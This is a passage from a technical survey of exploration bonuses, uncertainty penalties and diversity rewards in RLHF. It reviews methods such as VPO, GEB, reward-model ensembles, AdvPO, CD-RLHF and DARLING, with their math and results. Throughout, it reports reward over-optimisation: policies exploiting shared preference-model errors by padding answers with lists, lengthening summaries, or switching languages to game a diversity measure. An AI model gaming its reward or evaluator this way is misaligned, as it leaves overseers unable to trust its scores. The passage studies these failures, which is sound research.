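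The algebra is correct, but the third step leaves out the offset c(x). With it included, V equals the average of c(x) over prompts, whatever the policy. The loss L doesn't depend on c(x), so the easiest way to raise V is to add a large constant to every score, which doesn't change the policy. Setting c(x) to zero prevents this, but then V is always zero and the bonus has no effect. In either case, V(r) alone gives no incentive to explore.

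The conclusion changes if the designer fixes the offset differently. VPO requires scores to average zero over the answers of a chosen calibration policy. SELM gets a similar effect by subtracting the reference policy's average score. The table shows V for three policies under three conventions. In this example, the prompt has two answers, the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and β = 0.5.

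| Policy's probability of B | Offset set to zero | Scores average zero over the reference policy's answers | B's score fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | −1.10 |

The first convention produces the cancellation that Li and colleagues describe. Under the second, the bonus grows as the policy moves towards the rare answer, so their lemma doesn't apply. Under the third, the bonus discourages that move. In general, the bonus pushes the policy away from whichever answers set the zero point, so the choice of convention determines which way the policy explores, even though it doesn't affect any comparison.

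So the lemma is a valid objection to the bonus as people often write it, but not to VPO's formulation, which includes the calibration from the start. Li and colleagues accept that XPO, SELM and VPO have an effect as implemented, which they attribute to adaptations and approximations. They object more specifically that VPO's online runs calibrate on rejected answers, whose scores need not average zero. VPO's guarantee assumes a calibration policy chosen independently of the algorithm, so this is a gap between its theory and its practice, but it doesn't make the bonus constant.

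### Other penalties

Some designers replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance between policies, such as the Hellinger distance or forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. Li and colleagues find that the exploration bonus then pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, which is worse than a bonus of zero. Under forward KL, for example, V becomes β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's answers, plus a constant. That average is largest when π equals π_ref.

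To test this, they trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the bonus exactly as the formula gives it. Under Hellinger distance and forward KL, the bonus lowered the win rate in three of the four cases. The largest drop was for Mistral under forward KL, from 51.1% to 47.5%.

This failure also depends on the offset. If the scores average zero over the reference policy's answers, V is smallest at the reference policy instead of largest, because these distance measures are convex. The bonus then pushes the policy away from the reference policy again. It still does not fully satisfy the first premise, because under forward KL the push is stronger for answers that are rarer under the reference policy only until the policy has doubled their probability.

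### GEB's remedy

Li and colleagues' own method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward inside V. This term depends on the reference policy and offsets the pull of the penalty. After simplification, the bonus averages a function over the reference policy's answers, and the function falls as π, the probability the policy gives an answer, rises. Under a KL penalty, they test functions including −π and 1/π, and the −log π bonus of XPO and SELM belongs to the same family. Li and colleagues prove that such bonuses meet their condition for optimism under KL and related penalties. In practice they compute the bonus only on rejected answers, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely.

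The size of κ is hard to interpret without knowing which function it multiplies. In one experiment, the three versions of GEB used weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues recommend looking at the ratio of the weighted bonus to the main loss instead. Performance was stable when that ratio was between one in a million and one in a hundred. Above that range the bonus interfered with learning from the comparisons, and below it the results returned to those of plain DPO.

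The next table gives win rates against the starting model under a KL penalty, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| GEB, −π | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| GEB, 1/π | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.6 | 74.6 |

The gains are 2 to 3 points for Mistral and 1 to 2 for Llama. When the other two penalties are included, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had p-values below 0.05. GEB's lead over the older bonuses is less certain. In single runs with Mistral, XPO's win rate of 79.7% matched that of the weakest version of GEB, and with Llama, SELM's 74.2% was slightly below GEB's 74.3% to 75.0%.

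These win rates measure the proxy score because the same preference model, URM, supplied the training comparisons and decided which responses won. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.7% to 28.3% with one version of GEB and to 26.1% with another, but fell to 24.9% with the third.

The clearest gains came on problems chosen because they required exploration. Li and colleagues removed every mathematics problem that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. Across three benchmarks, the average chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 56.9% with DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. A program checked the answers in this experiment, so the novelty reward could not lead the policy to exploit a flawed preference score.

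GEB's condition for optimism depends on how rare an answer is under the reference policy, not on how uncertain its quality is. Gibberish is extremely rare and clearly bad, yet by this condition it should get one of the strongest pushes, as the robot arm's waving does under a count bonus. In practice, the comparisons limit this effect, and the policies didn't end up producing nonsense. With the KL penalty, GPT-4 rated their answers on a scale from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (meaningless). DPO averaged 1.24, and the three versions of GEB averaged 1.08, 1.32 and 1.19.

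## Penalising uncertain scores, and using both signs

When no more comparisons will be collected, a policy gains nothing by trying answers that the preference model can't score reliably. Many designers then do the opposite of RUNE and subtract a measure of uncertainty from the score, so that the policy avoids such answers.

Uncertain scores are penalised because training selects for high scores. Suppose 100 unfamiliar answers all have a true value of 0.5, and the preference model scores each one with an independent error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8. The highest of the 100 scores will be around 2.5, which is higher than the score of a familiar answer that has a true value of 2 and is scored accurately. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the 2.5 to 1.7, so the familiar answer ranks first.

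### The lowest score and the variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which Coste and colleagues published in 2023, tests this idea on language models. They trained five preference models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combined the five scores in three ways:

mean: average of the scores

worst case: lowest of the scores

variance-penalised: average of the scores − w·(variance of the scores)

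In the earlier door example, the three models scored slamming at 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6. The mean is 0.1, the worst case is −0.6, and the variance-penalised score at w = 0.5 is −0.06.

A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced human annotators, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is close to the rate at which human annotators disagree. The first test was best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Of the three rules, only the mean still over-optimised with noisy labels. All three beat single preference models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

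Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, β = 0.01, to stop it. A single preference model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of w = 0.1. This suggests that caution helped by keeping the policy from drifting towards answers that some of the models overrated.

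### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 preference models per task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on the outputs of trained policies, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

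Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore did better. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models, the selected summary beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. The ensemble figures use the plain mean, which usually did about as well as the cautious rules, so most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging.

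The arbitrary zero point of the scores matters here too. If one preference model scores every answer lower than the other models do, its score is always the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

No ensemble stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all its members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the preference models judged factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

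A little algebra shows why a variance penalty can't catch this. Write the score from model i as

Rᵢ = V + B + eᵢ

where V is the true value, B is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. V and B are the same for every model, so the variance of the scores depends only on the eᵢ. If five models all overrate lists by 2 points, their disagreement about lists is zero and so is the penalty.

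Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for averages. As the number of independently trained models n grows, the true value of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on V + B, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. Adding models therefore removes the eᵢ but not B. Removing the eᵢ can still take many models, because the worst-case constant in the bound grows exponentially as β falls.

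Shared errors are a particular problem when a designer also uses a novelty bonus. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

To avoid the cost of an ensemble, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single model. Its last layer computes the score by multiplying a list of numbers e, which summarises the prompt and answer, by a list of weights. The uncertainty is

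U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = c·I + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over all the answers in the comparison data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. U is small for an answer whose summary resembles many of those in the data. In the simplest case, each answer has a coordinate of its own, so that e is a single 1 among zeros. If the answer has appeared in n comparisons, the formula then reduces to

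U = b/√(n + c)

This is a count bonus with comparisons in place of visits, and here the designer subtracts it.

Penalising every answer separately can be too cautious, because the weights that are worst for one answer may not be worst for another. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the single set of last-layer weights within the confidence region that is worst for the policy as a whole. Suppose a policy splits its probability equally between two answers with summaries (1, 0) and (0, 1), M is the identity matrix and b = 1. The separate penalties average 1. The joint penalty is calculated from the average summary, (0.5, 0.5), and comes to 0.71, because no single error of the allowed size can lower both answers' scores by the full 1.

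Their method, AdvPO, also compares the policy's average summary with that of a set of reference answers, so a policy that matches the references on average is not penalised. In evaluations that combined GPT-4 with human labelling, AdvPO's summaries beat those of ordinary PPO in 75% of cases and lost in 18%. Much of that margin came from the reference answers, which were good in this dataset. When ordinary PPO used them too, AdvPO won 55% to 39%. On a dialogue dataset with noisier references, it beat ordinary PPO by 31% to 20%, with the rest tied.

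### Two signs from one formula

These rules began as separate heuristics, each with its own weight to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one expression. They replace the single score r with a probability distribution p over possible scores, and ask which number should represent p in training.

For the cautious answer, imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays τ for every nat of KL divergence between the two:

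cautious value = min over Q of [average of r under Q + τ·KL(Q, p)] = −τ·log E[exp(−r/τ)]

Suppose p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The adversary's best move is then to slide the whole curve down by some distance d, which costs τ·d²/(2σ²). The result, μ − d + τ·d²/(2σ²), is lowest at d = σ²/τ, where it equals

μ − σ²/(2τ)

The optimistic answer comes from a Bayesian argument. It treats exp(r/τ) as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal, and averages this over p. The average of exp(r/τ) for a normal distribution is exp(μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ gives

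μ + σ²/(2τ)

The Bayesian argument yields only the plus sign, and the adversarial argument yields only the minus sign. The paper's abstract puts both results in one formula with a ± sign, which could wrongly suggest that either argument can yield either sign.

The plus sign is a weak argument for exploration, though. A policy that maximised its expected score would use μ and ignore σ. The σ term appears because the exponential weight rises more for a score above the mean than it falls for one equally far below. At τ = 1, an answer equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 gets an average weight of 4.2, while one certain to be worth 1 gets 2.7. The calculation doesn't include future comparisons, so the bonus is the same whether or not anyone will judge the answer.

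With τ = 1, the two formulas rank a familiar answer and a new one differently:

| Answer | μ | σ | Cautious value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| New | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.52 |

The familiar answer scores higher under caution, and the new one scores higher under optimism. The choice of τ matters as much as the sign, since the new answer also scores higher under caution once τ exceeds about 1.6. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient β for simplicity, to avoid tuning an extra weight, but they note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting τ to 0.05, the value of β in the earlier summarisation example, would give the new answer a penalty of 6.4 points.

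The three ensemble rules are special cases. As τ grows, the adversary has less effect and the cautious value approaches the mean; as τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. The variance penalty is the formula for normally distributed scores, with w = 1/(2τ), and it can be very inaccurate when the scores aren't normal. If eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At τ = 0.1, the exact cautious value is −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −2.6, far below the lowest score in the ensemble.

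### Optimism for collecting, caution for the final policy

The designer can use both signs at different stages, adding uncertainty to the scores while new comparisons are still correcting them and subtracting it once the comparisons have stopped.

VPO, from Cen, Mei and colleagues, builds this into one objective. L is again the misfit to the comparisons, and V the best value any policy could reach:

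with new comparisons arriving: minimise L(r) − κ·V(r)

with a fixed set of comparisons: minimise L(r) + κ·V(r)

In the earlier small case, answer B won half of its 100 comparisons with A. Optimism at κ = 10 raised B's score by about 0.1, and reversing the sign lowers it by the same amount. The fixed-data version also amounts to a game against an adversary, who picks the scores that are worst for the policy but is penalised for fitting the comparisons badly. A larger κ reduces this penalty and makes the policy more cautious.

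Written in terms of the policy, the change is just as small. Both versions add a term to the DPO loss:

±κβ·(average of log π(y) over the calibration policy's answers)

The plus sign, used for new data, pushes the policy away from those answers, and the minus sign, used for fixed data, pulls it towards them. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, caution means an additional penalty for leaving it. This penalty is a crude substitute for uncertainty, because it treats a rare answer that people have compared many times the same as one that nobody has seen.

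Cen, Mei and colleagues tested the cautious version on multiple-choice science questions with three language models. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. They tested the optimistic version on other tasks, including summarisation. These experiments support each half of the proposal, but none combined the two by collecting comparisons with the plus sign and then training a final policy on the same comparisons with the minus sign.

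The table's two answers show how the switch could work. The optimistic rule selects the new answer, and annotators compare it with the familiar one. If the new answer's estimated value stays at 1.2, four comparisons are enough to reduce σ² from 0.64 to 0.39. Its cautious value is then 1.005, so it scores higher than the familiar answer under both rules. If annotators keep preferring the familiar answer, μ falls and both rules stop selecting the new one. Knowing the new answer's true value before choosing would raise the expected result to 1.43, compared with 1.2 for always choosing the new answer and 1.0 for always choosing the familiar one.

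### When the switch is safe

All of this assumes that labels arrive, that exploratory answers do no harm, and that σ is about right.

Without labels, the optimistic value of the new answer stays at 1.52 however often the policy gives it. Caution may still be useful after labels arrive. Wolf and colleagues still found over-optimisation after four rounds, even when they combined the preference models from successive rounds by averaging their scores or taking the lowest.

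Whether exploration does harm depends on who receives the answers. If the normal distribution in the example is accurate, the new answer has a 40% chance of being worse than the familiar one and a 7% chance of having a true value below zero. A user may act on a bad answer, and an agent with access to real systems may do something irreversible. For text, a separate explorer whose outputs go only to annotators largely avoids this problem. Even then, exploration can lower performance at first. In simulations with 10 or 50 possible answers, optimistic VPO did slightly worse than the same method without the bonus for about the first 100 rounds, but better in the long run.

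The third assumption is the weakest. Hahami and colleagues point out that with five preference models, the estimate of σ² has a relative standard error of 71%. Suppose the new answer has a true σ² of 0.64 and the ensemble estimates its mean score exactly. Penalising uncertainty will still favour the new answer whenever the estimated variance is below 0.41, which happens in about 37% of five-member ensembles if the scores are normally distributed.

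Shared errors do more lasting damage, and their direction matters. If all the models overrate an answer, the cautious rule fails to penalise it, but the policy will produce it often and annotators can mark it down. If they all underrate an answer, the optimistic rule gives it no bonus and the policy rarely produces it, so the error goes unnoticed. A novelty bonus that doesn't depend on the ensemble could lead the policy to try such an answer.

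### A case for neither sign

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a designer may need neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. They prove that a policy trained on the plain estimates can match the best known guarantees for optimistic and pessimistic methods, whether it collects new data or learns from a fixed dataset. With new data, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows only as log T. In their simulations, plain estimates did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

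The KL penalty makes this possible. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every answer between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its reference probability. A policy within those limits keeps sampling every answer, so it keeps collecting some information about all of them.

The amount of information depends on β. One of their bounds for training on new data contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that online DPO can stay stuck for a time that grows exponentially in 1/β. Ordinary sampling explores enough when the KL penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, the guarantee still holds and may require far too many comparisons to be useful.

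Wu and colleagues also assume that the preference model can represent the true preferences. Under that assumption, enough comparisons will remove any error. But an error such as overrating lists may be harder to remove if it comes from the model's pretraining or from the limits of what it can represent.

### A bonus and a penalty in the same reward

A designer might want a novelty bonus for variety and an uncertainty penalty for safety, and put both into one reward:

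r = μ + λ·(novelty) − w·(uncertainty)

If the two measures are the same quantity, only the difference λ − w matters. When λ = w, the terms cancel and the policy trains on μ alone.

The cancellation is only partial if one term uses the standard deviation and the other the variance. A bonus of λσ minus a penalty of σ²/(2τ) is positive when σ is below 2λτ, negative when σ is above it, and largest at σ = λτ. The combined terms therefore favour moderately uncertain answers, perhaps without the designer intending it. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, they add the most reward at σ = 0.5 and reduce the reward when σ is above 1.

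The bonus and the penalty can serve separate purposes when they measure different things, as a count bonus and uncertainty about preferences do. The table uses 1/√n for both, where n is the number of outputs for the bonus and the number of comparisons for the penalty, and sets λ = w = 0.5.

| Times produced | Times compared | Bonus | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
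| 2,500 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The combined reward favours answers that this policy has hardly tried but that people have already compared many times, for instance in an older dataset. This is sensible when the preference model is frozen, since the policy varies its answers where the scores are reliable. It is the wrong target for collecting comparisons, because it steers the policy away from the slammed door case in the second row, where new comparisons would be most useful.

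## Experiments that add novelty to a learned reward in language models

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the full sum of preference score, KL penalty and novelty bonus on language models. Its method, CD-RLHF, adapts the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to text and can give a bonus for every token the policy writes. A small network encodes the text so far, as represented by the last hidden layer of the frozen reference policy, and a second small network predicts the encoding after the next token. The bonus is the prediction error. Both networks train on that error, so familiar continuations should gradually receive smaller bonuses.

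CD-RLHF omits the original module's inverse model, which tied its features to the agent's actions. An encoder trained only to make its own output predictable can reduce the prediction error by giving all states similar features. The bonus would then shrink even if the policy had not visited those states more often.

Only tokens that were not the policy's most probable choice can earn a bonus. About 20% of tokens are eligible, or seven in a 35-token summary. The rule partly rewards randomness, because a policy that spreads its probability more evenly picks its most probable token less often. A control that gave every eligible token the same fixed bonus would show how much the prediction error adds, but the paper doesn't include one.

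Sun and colleagues then normalise the bonus by subtracting its mean and, in the formula as printed, dividing by its variance. As a result, the bonus as a whole doesn't fade during training unless λ falls. If every prediction error halves, the normalised bonus doubles, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would leave it unchanged. Either way, familiar tokens lose reward only relative to less familiar ones.

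The effect of the bonus also depends on whether the mean is taken over one response or a whole batch, which the paper doesn't specify. If it is taken over one response, the bonuses in each response add up to zero. With γ = 1, as in these experiments, the bonus then only moves credit between tokens and leaves the best policy unchanged, much like a potential-based reward.

The weight λ was 0.04 for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and between 0.04 and 0.08 for two smaller Llama models. Sun and colleagues kept λ small because the raw bonus was much larger than the preference score. The table gives results for Gemma-2B on summarising Reddit posts. The diversity score reflects the proportion of one- to five-token sequences that are distinct across ten summaries of the same post.

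| Training | Diversity | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.404 | −0.52 |
| RLHF | 0.213 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with sentence-level diversity rewards | 0.236 | 0.95 |
| CD-RLHF | 0.284 | 0.95 |
| CD-RLHF, no bonus for the top 3 tokens | 0.269 | 0.94 |
| CD-RLHF, no bonus for the top 10 tokens | 0.261 | 0.95 |

RLHF cut diversity roughly in half, and the bonus recovered 37% of the loss. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus for every token, diversity was about the same as in the standard setting, but the preference score fell to 0.88, below that of plain RLHF. This is the closest the paper comes to varying λ, since about five times as many tokens received a bonus. But it doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because it also changed which tokens received a bonus.

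Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 made the summaries more varied and lowered the preference score, with or without the bonus. Like the bonus, the KL penalty increases diversity here, because the reference policy is more varied than the policy RLHF produces.

### Rewarding the whole sentence

The baseline in the third row comes from a 2024 red-teaming method by Hong and colleagues, which aims to find many different prompts that make a model misbehave. It rewards each response for differing from other samples in wording and in meaning, and adds a small token-level reward for entropy. Sun and colleagues mostly weighted the wording and meaning rewards at 0.5 or 1.

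CD-RLHF had the higher diversity score in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-7B on summaries, where the sentence-level rewards scored 0.145 for diversity against CD-RLHF's 0.136, but had a lower preference score, 1.87 against 2.02. The two methods were closer on preference scores, with CD-RLHF higher in four combinations, tied in two and lower in two.

Each method appears at only one setting per combination, so the comparison can't show which offers the better trade-off between diversity and preference score. Sentence-level rewards at a larger weight might match CD-RLHF's diversity at the same preference score or fall well short. Settling this would require plotting diversity against preference score for each method at several weights.

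### Did quality stay the same?

Sun and colleagues conclude that CD-RLHF maintains quality comparable to standard RLHF. Their main evidence is the preference score, which comes from the same model that supplied the reward in training. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 could therefore reflect better summaries or over-optimisation. The same ambiguity applies to the finding that CD-RLHF reached its final score sooner, at about step 2,500 of 4,640.

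In one outside check with Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 compared summaries for 50 prompts and preferred the one from CD-RLHF 27 times and the one from RLHF 23 times. This result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 40% to 67%. Each summary was also the best of ten by preference score, which favours the more varied policy. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a policy whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 can average 0.3 points less than one with a standard deviation of 0.8 and still match it on the best of ten. A user who receives a single summary from the more varied policy would then get a lower-scoring one on average.

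The other check, on MT-Bench, gave more favourable results. GPT-4 grades the answers to this set of general questions, and CD-RLHF raised the overall score for all four models, by between 0.10 and 0.47 points. These models had trained on comparisons derived from GPT-4's own scores, so GPT-4 has the same role here as the gold model in the over-optimisation experiments. Its grades can reveal where the preference model failed to match GPT-4's judgement, but not where that judgement was wrong. Human annotators compared outputs only for diversity.

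The paper's sample summaries contain errors that the preference score might miss. One post is by a 23-year-old considering a master's degree in speech language pathology. Of five CD-RLHF summaries of the post, one describes the poster as female, which the post doesn't mention, and contains the non-word "grearndschools". Another gives the field as "SPEECH/PHARM/PEDIATRIC psychology". These errors create distinct token sequences, which raise the diversity score. Five summaries of one post can't establish a trend, but they show why a diversity score needs a separate accuracy check.

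### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the preference score by a diversity score, so they don't have to choose λ. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This score measures diversity rather than novelty because each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt.

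The table compares the product with a sum at λ = 2 for three answers from one group.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum, λ = 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, same meaning as three others | 0.9 | 0.57 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Good, unlike all the others | 0.8 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| Poor, unlike all the others | 0.1 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks the poor answer above the good common one whenever λ exceeds 1.87, while the product ranks it far below. The product penalizes poor but unusual answers less reliably as the policy repeats itself. If seven of the eight answers share a meaning, each has a diversity of 1/7, and the eighth gets a higher reward than they do if its quality is more than a seventh of theirs.

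This protection fails when the quality score is wrong. Suppose the preference model gives the poor answer 0.8 instead of 0.1. On quality alone, it would still rank below the good common answer at 0.9, but its product is now 0.80, which ties it for first place. The product multiplies each scoring error by the answer's diversity, so an error on the most unusual answer counts in full, while the same error on the common answer shrinks to 57% of its size. The product therefore gives the most weight to errors on unusual answers, where preference models tend to make their largest errors.

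The product also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the preference scores. Adding 2 to every score in the table gives the good common answer 2.9 × 0.57 = 1.66 and the poor one 2.1 × 1 = 2.1, so their order reverses. The algebra shows why. With r for the score, d for diversity and c for the amount added,

(r + c)·d = r·d + c·d

The second term is an ordinary diversity bonus with a weight of c. Multiplying therefore still includes a bonus weight, set implicitly by the score's zero point. If an answer's score is negative, being different lowers its reward.

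### What DARLING's results show

Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 user prompts, using scores from Athene, an open preference model. The KL coefficient was only 0.001. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they used outside judges to measure quality. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing.

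For the 8-billion-parameter model, DARLING's win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.2%, compared with 48.7% for GRPO trained on the preference score alone. On creative prompts from Arena-Hard, the win rates were 68.8% and 61.1%. In a separate test of variety, the model trained with DARLING averaged 5.49 different answers, compared with 2.08 for GRPO and 5.28 for the model before either kind of training.

Part of the improvement in quality comes from a change unrelated to diversity. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies noise when the scores in a group are close together. GRPO without that division scored 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts. Compared with this fairer baseline, multiplying the reward by diversity added 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on the creative prompts, and more than doubled the number of different answers from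 2.28. On Arena-Hard's difficult general prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and ordinary GRPO scored 33.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them. Li and colleagues normalised both rewards before adding them, and got 53.2% on AlpacaEval, 69.2% on the creative prompts and 5.23 different answers. They tried only one relative weight, so their results don't show how quality changes as diversity gets more weight.

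The choice of diversity measure made a larger difference. When Li and colleagues counted distinct four-word sequences instead of distinct meanings, judges rated the answers about as highly, but the number of different answers was only 3.59. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, the policy exploited this measure by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

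### Studies that vary the weight

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes closest to showing how independently measured quality changes as the weight on novelty rises. Its method, MoDA, tells one model to answer as "role 1" to "role 6" and rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five. For comparison, the study also trained versions that simply added this distance to a preference model's quality reward, with weights of 1, 10 and 100. These weights are less extreme than they look, because two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are only 0.1 apart by this measure.

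Diversity rose modestly at a weight of 1 and substantially at 10 and 100, but at the two higher weights, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell when the prompt assigned a role. This is evidence that a large weight on a learned reward can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The tested weights are a factor of ten apart, so the results don't identify the best one. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the open-ended answers that earned the bonus got better or worse.

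MoDA itself gives the diversity reward only to answers that pass a quality threshold, which it sets separately for each prompt. The threshold comes from the preference scores of five answers by the starting model:

threshold = lowest score + α·(highest score − mean score)

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores moves the threshold by the same amount, so the arbitrary zero point has no effect. This solves one problem with gating a preference model, but a bad answer can still pass the threshold if the model overrates it.

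With Qwen3-8B answering directly, MoDA raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 73.2%. About five sixths of that gain came from two multiple-choice benchmarks on which the starting model did unusually badly. When the model reasoned before answering, accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%, while diversity roughly quadrupled. On NoveltyBench, which scores sets of open-ended answers, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The accuracy benchmarks used ordinary prompts and the NoveltyBench test used the diverse roles, so the drop in quality did not show up in the accuracy scores.

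*Forty Shades of Blue* also retested DARLING on Qwen3-8B. With DARLING's own choice of training prompts, average accuracy hardly changed, at 62.7%. With MoDA's mixture of prompts, it fell to 57.9%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 63.5%. The comparison doesn't include a run that used DARLING's settings with the preference score alone, so it can't show how much of the loss came from rewarding diversity.

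Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, varied λ more finely in a role-playing task. A language model supplied the preference reward by comparing pairs of answers, and the bonus depended on each answer's distance from the average of its group. As λ rose, the number of distinct clusters of answers increased steadily, while the score for staying in character hardly changed. With λ above 0.8, the answers formed over 30% more clusters than with GRPO.

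The flat score is limited evidence because it may be too lenient to show modest harm. It was 4.97 without the diversity reward and 4.99 with it, on what appears to be a five-point scale, so it had almost no room to improve. A second score, for basic response quality, fell from 2.81 to 2.60 when Cao and colleagues added the diversity reward. They attribute the fall to a real trade-off, but they plotted only the first score against λ.

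The same study shows how much a weight's effect depends on the other reward. Replacing the pairwise reward with ordinary preference scores raised the average number of groups from 2.3 to 7.7 and cut the in-character score from 4.99 to 4.22. Cao and colleagues conclude that diversity had come to dominate training.

### A bonus alongside a changing rubric

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) train a model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge compares eight stories in pairs on written criteria, such as plot and character, and each story's reward is its win rate. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with half the total weight on the newest. Because the target keeps changing, the model has less time to exploit the judge's mistakes on any single criterion.

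An optional novelty bonus rewards stories whose internal representations differ from others in the batch. The bonus is hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where h is the story's representation and Σ is a matrix built from all the representations in the batch. It has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty penalty in AdvPO, but the sign is opposite and Σ is built from current stories instead of past comparisons. The bonus is normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its weight λ is 0 or 0.1.

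Even at a weight of 0.1, the bonus varies about 30% as much as the quality reward if the judge ranks eight stories consistently on one criterion, because their win rates then have a standard deviation of 0.33. Normalising each batch also prevents the bonus from fading, even if all eight stories are nearly identical.

The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.2 judged the win rates, which are against the starting model. The "usefulness" bonus rewards a story if showing it to the model as an example makes the other stories easier to predict.

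| Version | FictionBench wins (%) | Creative Writing Bench wins (%) | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |
| Novelty bonus | 60.0 | 48.9 | 82.2 |
| Novelty and usefulness bonuses | 66.0 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| No bonus, three other orders of criteria | 73.9 to 81.0 | 51.4 to 72.1 | 80.2 to 80.9 |

Motwani and colleagues write that the bonuses sometimes offer strong gains, especially together. In this table, the novelty bonus lowered both win rates and raised only the LechMazur score, a grade of stories on 18 criteria. Stories can apparently score higher on such criteria and still lose more often in direct comparisons.

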